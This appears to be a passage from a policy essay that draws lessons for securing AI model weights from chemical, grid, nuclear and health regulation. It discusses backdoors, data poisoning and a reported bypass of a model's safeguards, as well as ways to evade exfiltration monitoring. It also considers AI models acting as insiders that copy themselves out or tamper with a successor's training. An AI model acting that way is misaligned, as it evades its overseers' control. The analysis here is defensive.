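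Each high-risk site then had to assess its weaknesses and write a security plan. The plan had to meet 18 performance standards for things such as fences, building access, computer security and background checks. Once the government had approved the plan, inspectors were supposed to visit every two years, and officials could order the company to fix any problems.

This design avoided a weakness of the voluntary pipeline programme, in which the operators of more than a third of the most important systems said they had no critical sites. A chemical company could not exempt itself by deciding that its plant was unimportant. It could still misreport its chemical holdings, so the department later added a review to check the figures. Training computation, which a regulator can also verify, could similarly be used to decide which AI developers are covered.

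The performance standards also let companies choose measures that suited their sites. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university laboratory that holds dangerous chemicals. A rule requiring a perimeter fence would make little sense on an open campus, where locks and guards at one building would protect the chemicals better.

### Whether the chemical rules worked

The programme started slowly. Representative Charles Dent told a hearing that, by the end of 2011, officials had approved none of the more than 4,000 security plans companies had submitted (The Washington Times, 2012). Compliance inspections could begin only after approval, so for over four years companies had to plan their security but almost no one checked whether they carried out the plans. If an AI regulator moved that slowly, many frontier models would be obsolete before it reviewed how developers protected them.

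The government eventually caught up. Murray, the official in charge of chemical security at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (2023) that her staff had been averaging 160 inspections a month. At that rate they could visit all 3,200 sites every 20 months.

Supporters of the programme cited two figures as evidence that it worked. A speech in the Congressional Record (2023) credits it with cutting the number of high-risk facilities from more than 7,000 to fewer than 3,500. Some of that fall may be a real improvement, since a plant that stores less of a dangerous chemical has less for a terrorist to steal or release. But companies may also have closed plants or moved chemicals elsewhere. The department changed how it scored risk and reassessed 26,828 facilities with the new method, so some sites may have left the list without becoming safer.

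The other figure comes from the Department of Homeland Security, which said that facilities had increased their security measures by almost 60 percent, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. More measures do not necessarily make a site much harder to attack. In 2018 GAO found that the department was measuring the programme's performance by comparing the security measures in a facility's first plan with those in the approved version. The department was not measuring how much less vulnerable the facility became once it had carried out the plan, and GAO asked it to do so.

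An AI regulator could avoid this mistake by recording how far testers get at each developer before and after repairs. If testers reached the weights in four of ten attempts one year and one of ten the next, that would be some evidence of progress, though with so few attempts the drop could be luck.

In 2020 GAO found that the department had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for the chemical rules in more than ten years and did not track its inspectors' cybersecurity training or skills. CISA then set up a process for regular reviews, including quarterly updates, which suggests the neglect was avoidable. An AI company that followed ten-year-old guidance would be protecting itself against attacks from before large language models existed.

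Companies gave the government detailed information about their chemicals, and the government built a secure system to share it with local emergency services. But when GAO asked 15 local emergency planning committees, whose areas contained 373 high-risk sites, 13 said they could not see the information in the system. Firefighters might therefore have arrived at a burning plant without knowing what was inside, even though the company had told the government. An AI reporting law should specify who will read the reports and what they will do with them.

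### After the chemical rules lapsed

Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate. Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023) quotes his argument that "every company has a self-incentive to protect hazardous chemicals". Opponents of a legal duty make much the same argument about model weights.

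Paul also objected that the burden favoured big companies, which can afford compliance officers, and that the programme duplicated other agencies' work, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced*. The programme did duplicate some work. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2021) identified eight other federal programmes whose requirements or guidance generally matched at least half of the 18 standards. At least 550 of the 3,300 facilities that the programme then covered, about one in six, were also subject to other programmes, so for many sites the lapse may have removed the main federal security rules.

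The chemical industry's main trade groups wanted to keep the programme. Companies had already paid for much of their security, and a common rule meant their competitors had to pay as well. Axios expected Congress to restore the programme that September, but lawmakers had still not done so three years later.

The lapse ended the duties of about 3,200 sites on the same day, so researchers could have compared the sites' security before and after. But CISA told GAO that it had not assessed the effects. The agency can no longer require companies to assess their own security, cannot collect the information that identified high-risk sites, and does not keep the old inspection data in a form that GAO could readily review. A legislature that wants to learn from an AI security law should therefore arrange for someone to keep the data even if the law expires.

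The best available evidence comes from inspections just before the lapse, more than a third of which identified security gaps, according to Murray. At 160 inspections a month, over 210 would have found gaps in the four months after the programme ended. GAO reports that, over the life of the programme, inspectors found problems such as incomplete or unmonitored intrusion alarms and missing background checks. Owners might have noticed some of these gaps themselves, and Murray's figure does not measure how serious the gaps were. But inspectors were still finding gaps at sites that had been under federal rules for years, which is a good argument for continuing to inspect companies after they pass once.

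Some of Murray's other claims are less convincing. The programme compared the names of chemical workers with the government's terrorist watchlist, and over its lifetime it identified more than ten people with possible ties to terrorism. Murray wrote that it would probably have found another in the four months since the lapse. But this vetting had run for about eight years, and ten cases in eight years is one every 9.6 months. The chance of at least one in four months would be:

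1 − e^(−4/9.6) ≈ 34%

The true chance may have been higher if the programme was checking more people by 2023 than in its early years. Murray was also campaigning for Congress to restore the programme, and a possible tie to terrorism does not show that someone was plotting an attack.

Representatives of all six companies and three trade associations that GAO interviewed about the lapse called the loss of this vetting the most significant challenge. Private companies could not replace it because they do not have access to the watchlist. CISA spent about $500,000 a year on the service and was continuously vetting about 500,000 people by July 2023, or roughly a dollar per person per year.

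AI developers similarly cannot search intelligence files for a job applicant's links to a foreign government. But this is an argument for government help, which can be provided without imposing a duty. GAO recommended that CISA find ways to offer voluntary vetting. CISA did not agree, citing difficulties such as the unknown number of companies that might apply.

CISA also runs ChemLock, a voluntary programme that offers chemical companies free security assessments and training. Murray called it "in no way a replacement" for the old rules. In 2025 the agency limited many services that required direct staff support, including some of ChemLock's. Its active chemical security staff had dropped from 214 in fiscal 2024 to 52 in fiscal 2025.

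In 2023, the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* reported fears that expertise would erode in both government and industry. The timing suggests that the lapse was not the main cause of the staff losses, since CISA still had nearly all of its chemical security staff in 2024 and many left later through resignation programmes. Companies told GAO that, as a result of the losses, they had less contact with CISA and no longer had experienced officials they knew there. Voluntary help for AI developers would be vulnerable to similar cuts, though a legal duty would not guarantee a well-staffed regulator either.

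### Why the electricity industry asked for binding rules

Electricity companies had voluntary standards for decades. In 1965, a failure that began in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without power. The industry then set up what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write common standards for keeping the grid running. Some companies did not fully follow them, and NERC could not force them to. It asked Congress for legal backing and received it in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

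The electricity industry body had reason to ask for binding rules because electricity companies depend on one another. If one neglects its equipment, the failure can spread to its neighbours' customers. AI developers have less reason to police each other, because a theft from one company does not shut down the others and might even help them by damaging a competitor. A theft could still hurt them by leading to strict new laws or frightening away customers, but these dangers are less immediate than a blackout.

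The electricity industry still writes its own standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves and enforces them. This arrangement draws on engineers' knowledge of the grid, but the standards can be lenient even though they are compulsory. A 2019 GAO review cited by Mitch and colleagues found that they did not fully cover the cybersecurity practices recommended by a leading standards organization.

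The electricity rules also did little to address physical attacks until after gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, in April 2013. The utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. The following year, federal regulators ordered NERC to write a physical security standard, CIP-014.

Under CIP-014, companies that own transmission lines must work out which of their substations could cause widespread failures if an attacker destroyed them. An outside party must then verify this risk assessment. If the verifier thinks an important substation is missing, the company must add it or record a technical reason for not doing so. The company then studies the threats to each critical site and writes a security plan, which an outside party must also review.

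Checking the risk assessment first is sensible because a mistake there affects everything that follows. An auditor who looked only at the security plan might approve the protection for three substations without noticing that the company had forgotten a fourth. An AI developer could similarly overlook a copy of its weights on an old research server. An AI law could therefore require an outsider to verify the developer's list of copies, and its choice of attackers to defend against, before judging its defences.

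Under CIP-014, the company still chooses the verifier and can reject its advice, so some conflict of interest remains. But the rule creates a written record of the disagreement. If an attacker later destroyed a substation that the verifier had wanted to add, the company would have to explain its decision to regulators and probably to a court.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations use a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat, including their skills, weapons and possible help from an insider. Power plants must defend against a threat of sabotage that could release radiation. A separate design basis threat covers the theft of material that could be used in a bomb, and applies to the few sites that hold large enough amounts of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The public versions leave out details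 such as the number of attackers.

An AI regulator could likewise describe theft and sabotage attackers separately. RAND's security levels describe attackers by their people, time and money, but only for theft. A description for sabotage might assume an attacker who wanted to poison training data or wreck a data centre rather than copy anything. The regulator could then see when a developer was well protected against one threat but not the other, which a single grade would hide.

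The commission also tests whether the defences work. At least once every three years, a trained team stages a mock attack on each nuclear power plant while the plant's guards try to stop it. This comes much closer to measuring security than reading a plan does, because a plan may not show that guards are too slow to reach the right door. However, plants know the date in advance, so they may perform better than they would without warning.

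The commission reports the overall results of these exercises to Congress but keeps the details of weaknesses secret. Outsiders can learn how many exercises took place and broadly how plants did, but not how hard the tests were. An AI regulator would have to keep similar secrets, but it could let a few cleared outside experts review the full results so that the public did not have to rely entirely on the regulator's account of its own tests.

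Between exercises, plants report performance indicators and security events, and the commission sends more inspectors to those with repeated or serious problems. It can also suspend or revoke a plant's licence, without which the plant cannot operate. This threat is much stronger than the loss of a government contract would be for a large AI developer. Of the options for AI, only the power to halt training or deployment under a law like SAFE-AI would be nearly as strong.

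### Checklists, inspectors and small firms

Strict rules are often criticised for encouraging a checklist mentality, which Mitch and colleagues fear under SAFE-AI. One cybersecurity expert they interviewed made this criticism, and other interviewees said such rules were too rigid for the variety of real workplaces. But a security manager who had to follow detailed rules on classified information found them easier to understand and follow because they were unambiguous. These are opinions, and nobody seems to have compared how often attackers succeed under different kinds of rules.

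The payment card scheme has detailed requirements, but a company that struggles to follow one as written can use a different measure if it shows that the alternative achieves the same purpose. An AI law could adopt the same compromise for RAND's 262 SL3 controls. Most companies would have clear instructions, and a developer with unusual systems would not have to install controls that are useless for them.

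Such exceptions need inspectors who can judge whether an alternative is good enough. The health department, which enforces HIPAA, has too few. HIPAA covers more than a million organizations, but the number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, and at one point there were only 60. If each investigator could audit 25 organizations a year, 60 of them would need more than 660 years to audit them all. The department therefore audits a small sample and relies heavily on complaints and breach reports. It also publishes a list, known in the industry as the "wall of shame", of breaches that affect more than 500 people.

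A frontier AI regulator would oversee so few developers that it could inspect each of them several times a year. It would need to do so because complaints and breach reports might never reveal a theft of weights.

When a company fails a check, most of these regulators usually let it write a repair plan with deadlines. They rarely impose fines or suspensions, which they save for serious, repeated or deliberate violations. This leniency makes companies more willing to admit problems. It works less well when a weakness is urgent, because a thief could copy a model's weights before the developer's repair deadline. An AI regulator might have to require temporary protection immediately, such as taking a badly protected copy of the weights offline, and allow more time for the permanent repair.

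Small companies find even flexible rules difficult to follow. Small health providers struggled to complete the risk assessments that HIPAA requires because they lacked expertise and found the rules complicated. Some small firms have avoided or given up defence work because of the security requirements. The government has responded with free training and advice for small defence contractors, and with templates and interactive tools for health providers.

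A similar template would help a small frontier developer carry out its first assessment and make different companies' results easier to compare. It could also turn into another checklist. One way to prevent that would be to ask each developer to describe the most likely way someone could steal or sabotage its weights, and then have the inspectors try it.

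## How physical and digital threats differ

Most security rules for pipelines, chemical plants, substations and reactors protect things that stay in one place. An inspector can visit them, and the owner usually notices when someone damages them. Model weights are files that a thief can copy from another continent, though the computers that hold them are in buildings that need power and cooling. An assessment modelled on those rules may therefore work much better for the buildings than for the weights.

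| Point of comparison | Pipeline | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Disruption, a ransom or publicity | A working model, a delay to a rival, or hidden influence over users |
| Whether the owner notices | Usually, because fuel stops | Destruction, yes; theft or secret alteration, perhaps never |
| Whether the owner can reverse it | Yes, by repairing the damage | Theft, no; destruction, if a backup survives; alteration, only after finding it |
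| How many places need guarding | Long stretches of pipe, with pumps and valves | Every copy, and everyone and everything that can read one |
| Whether distance protects | Against physical attackers only | Hardly at all against hackers |
| How attacks scale | One physical attack damages one place | One flaw can expose several companies; one altered model can reach millions of users |
| Likely attackers | Activists, criminals and states | For theft, criminals, insiders and states; for alteration, mainly states and insiders |

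### Why a theft is hard to notice or undo

A thief who taps a pipeline has to haul the fuel away, and the operator can measure that less arrives than it pumped in. Someone who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to measure, and can make more copies for almost no money. Police who seized a computer holding stolen weights could not be sure they had found the only copy.

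A pipeline operator can repair the damage and resume deliveries, as Colonial Pipeline did after a week. A developer that discovers its model was stolen can warn people and investigate, but it mostly has to wait for newer models to make the stolen one obsolete.

Secrecy also weakens deterrence. The more than 20 experts who helped rank the proposals in *AI Security Priorities* rated a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important. A government can threaten retaliation only if it can work out who attacked. Drone strikes are hard to hide, but the victim of a secret theft or alteration may be unable to identify the attacker. A duty to report break-ins would help, because investigators cannot trace an attack they don't know about.

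The likely attackers also depend on the attack's purpose. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to tamper with a model, with insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely. They leave out ordinary criminals, who can make more money from theft or ransomware. A developer well prepared for a criminal gang could therefore have the wrong defences against tampering.

### How long a theft takes

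The size of the file gives developers one advantage. Suppose that a model has one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. The file is one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. At one gigabit per second, copying it takes:

8 × 10^12 / 10^9 = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

Sending about a terabyte of model weights over a network at ten megabits per second takes about nine days. A thief can shorten this by compressing the model first. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of one byte halves the time, though it makes many models slightly worse.

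| Connection speed | 1 terabyte | 0.5 terabytes, after compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |

A slow connection helps only if someone is watching it. Suppose that a security team reviews outgoing traffic once a day and has a 30 percent chance of noticing the theft each time. If the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one of nine catches it is:

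1 − 0.7^9 ≈ 96%

At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy all of a model's weights between two reviews. Interrupting the copying is worthwhile because half of a model's weights will not normally run as a working model, whereas half a tanker of stolen fuel is still worth half as much as a full one.

A limit on outgoing data works like a vault door, which delays a burglar until the guards arrive. But the limit can delay the theft of model weights by days, and the developer can tighten it without rebuilding anything. A similar limit would not protect a pipeline, because a saboteur does not need to take any fuel. Restricting the flow would hurt only the customers the pipeline exists to supply.

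RAND expected frontier models to grow substantially, which would make copying them easier to detect because a file ten times larger takes ten times as long to send at the same speed. But developers' connections also get faster, so the advantage lasts only if they strictly limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

A thief could still hide the file in a popular service's normal traffic by sending it slowly. At ten megabits per second, the theft would add about 108 gigabytes a day to the four terabytes of text in the earlier example, an increase of less than 3 percent. The developer also needs an approved way around its own limit, because it has to move weights whenever it opens a new data centre, and an attacker who can approve a transfer would not have to send the file slowly.

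The limit protects research secrets even less, because they may be only a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart points out in *Security* (2025), a talk on protecting data centres and weights.

### Guarding every copy

Operators cannot guard every mile of a long pipeline, but they can accept this because damage is usually local and they can repair it. An AI developer has fewer places to guard but cannot undo a theft of its model weights. If it keeps spare copies to recover from sabotage, it has to weigh that benefit against the added risk of theft.

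Suppose that a developer keeps five copies, and that each has a 2 percent chance of being stolen in a year and a separate 2 percent chance of destruction. If these events are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one copy is:

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

The chance of losing all five copies is 0.02^5, or about three in a billion. With a single copy, the chance of loss and the chance of theft would each be 2 percent. Keeping four extra copies therefore almost eliminates the risk of losing the model but makes theft nearly five times as likely.

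The three-in-a-billion figure is much too low because one event can destroy several copies, for example if they share a power supply, a backup program or an administrator's password. An assessor should ask what the copies have in common as well as how many there are. Two copies on different continents may be safer than five in one city, and they give a thief fewer targets.

Distance protects a pump from physical attack, but not from a hacker who can reach its controls remotely. It protects model weights less, because people normally use them over a network. RAND notes that commercial models have to stay available online, which limits how far developers can isolate them. Developers can still get some protection from distance by keeping spare copies offline, since a thief would have to go to the building to steal those copies.

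Digital attacks also scale more easily. A saboteur has to attack ten pumping stations one by one, while a hacker who finds a flaw in software that ten companies use can try it on all of them in an afternoon. Banerjee and Aarne describe a scenario in which Chinese spies poison a coding model so that it adds subtle flaws to American software. The developer finds out after nine months, and its customers have to distrust almost everything the model helped write. The developer could restore a clean copy of the model within hours, but replacing the code would take years.

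The scenario is fictional, and it assumes that companies deploy the code without catching the flaws. But it illustrates a harm that an assessment of the weights alone would miss. The harm from an altered model depends on how many people use it and whether they keep records of what it did.

### Attacks on data centres

A backup of the weights cannot replace buildings, power equipment or chips. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

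RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage at the Bahrain site to debris. But Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the site because AWS hosts American military work there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. AWS declined to comment on that claim.

AWS divides each region into availability zones with separate power, cooling and networks, so a region should keep working if it loses one zone. The March strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE. Bahrain lost one zone in March and another in April, which took the whole region offline.

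In September, AWS said that it could not recover customer data held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones, as Markovic reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). The facilities had suffered structural damage and lost power, and water from the fire-suppression systems had damaged equipment. AWS had advised its Bahrain customers to move after the first zone failed, and most moved before the second zone failed, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. They had about a month's warning, which an AI developer might not get.

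These reports are good evidence that backups can fail together, though none mentions the loss of a frontier model's weights. A developer with one copy in each Bahrain zone might have received the top rating for redundancy in February and had no copies left by May. The EU's Code of Practice, which does not cover backups, would not have prevented this.

Better planning can limit the harm from a physical attack. Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* describes a Russian attack that destroyed the Kyiv data centre of the hosting company MiroHost on 23 September. Only about one in 20 customers were affected, because the company had reserved computers in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia.

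Rules made for other reasons can prevent companies from spreading out like this. Russia requires companies to store certain data inside the country, and sanctions make it harder to keep backups abroad, according to CNA's *Ukraine’s drone strikes on Russian data centres*, a commentary by an academic. An American rule that kept weights at home to prevent theft would do less damage, since the United States has room for sites thousands of miles apart. A small country might have no safe site for a copy within its borders, and would then have to keep one abroad or go without.

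A surviving backup is also of limited use without chips to run it on. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. Mint's *Decoded* notes that the sites housed three supercomputers with advanced Nvidia chips, which Russia struggles to replace because of export restrictions. Damage to the power or cooling can stop a data centre even if its servers are unharmed.

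For a developer in a race, the lost time may matter more than the lost equipment. Suppose a training run has 60 days left when an attack destroys a third of its chips. If the developer has a recent backup and progress depends only on the number of chips, the run now needs 90 more days. Thiergart expects rivals to have a much stronger incentive to cause such delays once AI does most AI research. A country that was slightly ahead might then never recover its lead, though nobody knows how long an interruption would have to last to have that effect.

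Developers can take some precautions against drones. A researcher at the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, told Stokel-Walker that operators can put screens around generators and ventilation equipment and use radar and cameras to spot approaching aircraft. But aviation law generally forbids companies from jamming or shooting down drones without official permission. The UAE is considering spreading out a large AI project and putting parts of it underground. Doing the same would be expensive for a developer that had already built its data centre.

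In August, President Putin signed a decree that lets the Russian government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if the operator does not protect it adequately, including from drones, according to The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*. That seems unreasonably harsh for threats that only an army can stop. A duty to assess makes more sense, because officials would learn whether a developer has copies of its weights outside its main site and could then decide which sites to defend.

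### Secret alteration

A saboteur can plant a hidden behaviour in a model. Security researchers call this a backdoor, and they call the input that activates it a trigger. For example, a coding model might add a security flaw to software for an American government agency but write sound programs for everyone else. A pipeline's controls can also contain malicious code, but engineers know what each valve should do and can test it, whereas nobody has specified how a language model should respond to every request.

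A developer can't feasibly test every possible trigger. There are about 95 quadrillion possible strings of 12 lowercase letters, and testing a million a second would take roughly 3,000 years. An attacker can also require two triggers together, such as a type of software and a customer's name, so that the behaviour is unlikely to appear in the developer's tests.

Inspecting the weights directly is more promising, but researchers cannot yet read them reliably. Training spreads what the model has learned across billions of numbers, so inspectors cannot search for a malicious line as they would in a program. Banerjee and Aarne consider every current approach to this problem underdeveloped.

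An attacker can plant a backdoor without breaking into anything. Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, so someone can publish poisoned documents and hope that a developer collects them. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then exploit that text to get around the model's safeguards. One person carried out this attack, but getting a model to break its rules is easier than giving it a lasting loyalty to a foreign government.

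The earlier example of 250 malicious documents comes from a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. That number was enough to poison models of every size the researchers tested, up to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models learned from much more clean text.

Banerjee and Aarne write that the study suggests a small number of documents could poison a model of any size, but a trillion-parameter model is about 77 times larger than the largest one the researchers tested. The backdoor was also simple, since it only made the models produce gibberish. And the researchers put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, while a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's filters.

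If the number stays near 250, checking samples of the data will not help much. In a collection of one billion documents, 250 is one in four million. An inspector who read 10,000 at random would have about a 0.25 percent chance of seeing any of them. Automatic filters can read everything, but their designers have to know what to look for.

Attackers with inside access have better options. Developers use smaller private datasets to teach a finished model how to behave, and an employee who can see the filters can write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI system failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another experiment, a model generalized from its training examples to learn a trigger and a harmful response, neither of which appeared in the data.

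Cruder changes are easier to catch. If someone adds random errors to the weights, the model's test scores fall, and the developer can compare the model with an earlier saved version. Testers can detect a political bias that affects every topic by asking the model enough political questions. A fingerprint check will show whether someone has replaced the whole file, if the developer kept the original fingerprint where the attacker could not change it.

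Saboteurs could do damage without altering the model's behaviour, by introducing faults that make training slightly less efficient. Thiergart thinks such faults would be very hard to detect. A fault that wasted 5 percent of a $200 million training run would cost $10 million and look much like an ordinary bug.

A clean test result is weak evidence against a backdoor, so an assessment has to examine how the developer made the model. Assessors can ask where each dataset came from, who could edit it, and whether the developer recorded a fingerprint at every stage. They can also check whether the developer monitors the model for hidden behaviour after release. This is more like a food inspection than a pipeline inspection. Food inspectors check the ingredients and the kitchen because tasting the meal will not reveal every contaminant.

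### Where physical and digital attacks meet

An attacker who cannot get past a developer's software may find it easier to approach an employee. A foreign intelligence service could bribe an engineer, or threaten the engineer's relatives abroad, to get access that would take hackers months. Banerjee and Aarne warn about both junior researchers, who often work directly with the data and weights, and executives, who may be able to override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. An assessment that covered only engineers would miss the executives, who have the most power to make exceptions.

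Someone could also tamper with a server or network card before it reaches the data centre. The developer might then run good security software on a machine that a spy already controlled. Thiergart thinks American developers do not have time to move their whole supply chain to the United States, so they will need other controls. For example, a developer could measure outgoing data on equipment from a different manufacturer, so that one tampered device could not both send the weights out and hide the transfer.

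Physical access makes the limit on outgoing data much less useful. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and at ten gigabits per second an intruder could fill it in 13 minutes. Encryption protects weights copied from storage, but a running model must use them in readable form unless the chip itself protects them. *AI Security Priorities* lists a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights among its ten most important projects, which would make physical access less useful to a thief. The proposal is to design and build such a module, so a law could not yet require developers to buy one.

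Hackers can also do physical damage, as they did in Iran with Stuxnet. Malicious software called Triton later targeted industrial control systems. Computers control many of the pumps, chillers and electrical switches that data centres depend on. A state that wanted to stop a training run might be able to turn off the cooling remotely, which would be easier to deny than a drone strike. Developers often rent their data centres, so the assessor may need access to the landlord's systems as well as the developer's.

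A physical attack can also make digital theft easier. After the strikes in March, AWS customers had to move large amounts of data out of the Gulf quickly. A developer in that position would have to relax its limits on outgoing data, create new copies and give access to people who did not normally have it, all of which would help a thief already inside the network. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping an encrypted backup in another region beforehand, so that it had nothing to move in an emergency.

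AI developers have to consider a kind of insider that pipeline operators do not, which is the AI system itself. Thiergart argues that developers should treat their own models as potential insider threats, because a model working inside the company might try to copy itself out or take control of computers. Banerjee and Aarne add that a model could tamper with the training of its successor. They doubted that current models could do this but thought that later ones might. This possibility is a good reason for assessors to include AI agents alongside employees when they list who can read or change the weights.

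### What an AI assessment could borrow

The nuclear industry's practice of describing the attacker in advance suits model weights well. Without a description, a developer can call its security good because it stops amateurs, while an official worries about China. The number of attackers and their weapons matter in a raid on a reactor, but a description of a digital attacker would be more useful if it specified their time and money, the software flaws they can exploit, and any access they already have, such as one employee's laptop.

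Mock attacks may work even better for model weights than for guarded plants. Testers can try to steal a dummy file of the same size, so a successful test doesn't expose the real weights. They can also attack without warning, which is dangerous at a site with armed guards. *AI Security Priorities* ranked standards for such tests second for cost-effectiveness. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells these tests, as the paper discloses. Independent reviewers checked the paper's recommendations, but regulators should still compare the prices and results of several testers.

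Mock sabotage needs more care than mock theft, because nobody should plant a backdoor in a model that customers use. Testers could poison a small practice model and see whether the developer's filters and auditors detect the tampering. They could also simulate the loss of a data centre by making the developer restore its weights elsewhere. A regulator should score both tests separately from the theft exercise.

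A fixed perimeter suits physical sites better than it suits model weights. A refinery's fence will usually be in the same place next year, but a developer's boundary changes whenever it hires a contractor or rents more computers. In 2025, Thiergart said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. She also doubted that engineers would agree to move to remote data centres in the desert, so many will keep working off site. An assessor should therefore draw the boundary around every account, program and device that can reach the weights. A fence is still useful, mainly for protecting the servers and their power.

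Reviews every two or three years are also too slow for most digital defences. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to start moving through a network after breaking in. In the first nine months of 2026, the American government added 246 entries to its list of software flaws that attackers were exploiting. At that rate, a company that reviewed its defences every three years would face nearly 1,000 additions between reviews. Many would not affect its systems, but it would have to check which did.

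A developer does not need a full assessment every month. It could monitor its networks continuously and repeat the relevant part of the assessment when it finishes a more capable model, opens a new site or changes who can access the weights. Walls, generators and flood defences change slowly, so inspectors could review those every few years.

Counting losses is an unreliable way to judge whether assessment requirements work. A pipeline regulator can count shutdowns, but data breaches are harder to measure, as Stevenson's figures from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse show. The consumer group recorded 343 million exposures of personal data in the first half of 2026, but 275 million came from an unverified claim by the attackers of one education company. Public filings confirmed about 18,400 people affected in that case. If the count for a publicly known breach can be wrong by a factor of 15,000,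 a regulator will learn very little from a count of secret weight thefts.

A regulator could instead measure how well a developer detects theft. Testers would start copying a dummy file at ten megabits per second and record how much had left before anyone stopped them. A one-terabyte file would take just over nine days to copy at that rate, so if the developer's staff stopped the testers on the second day, at most about a fifth of it would have left.
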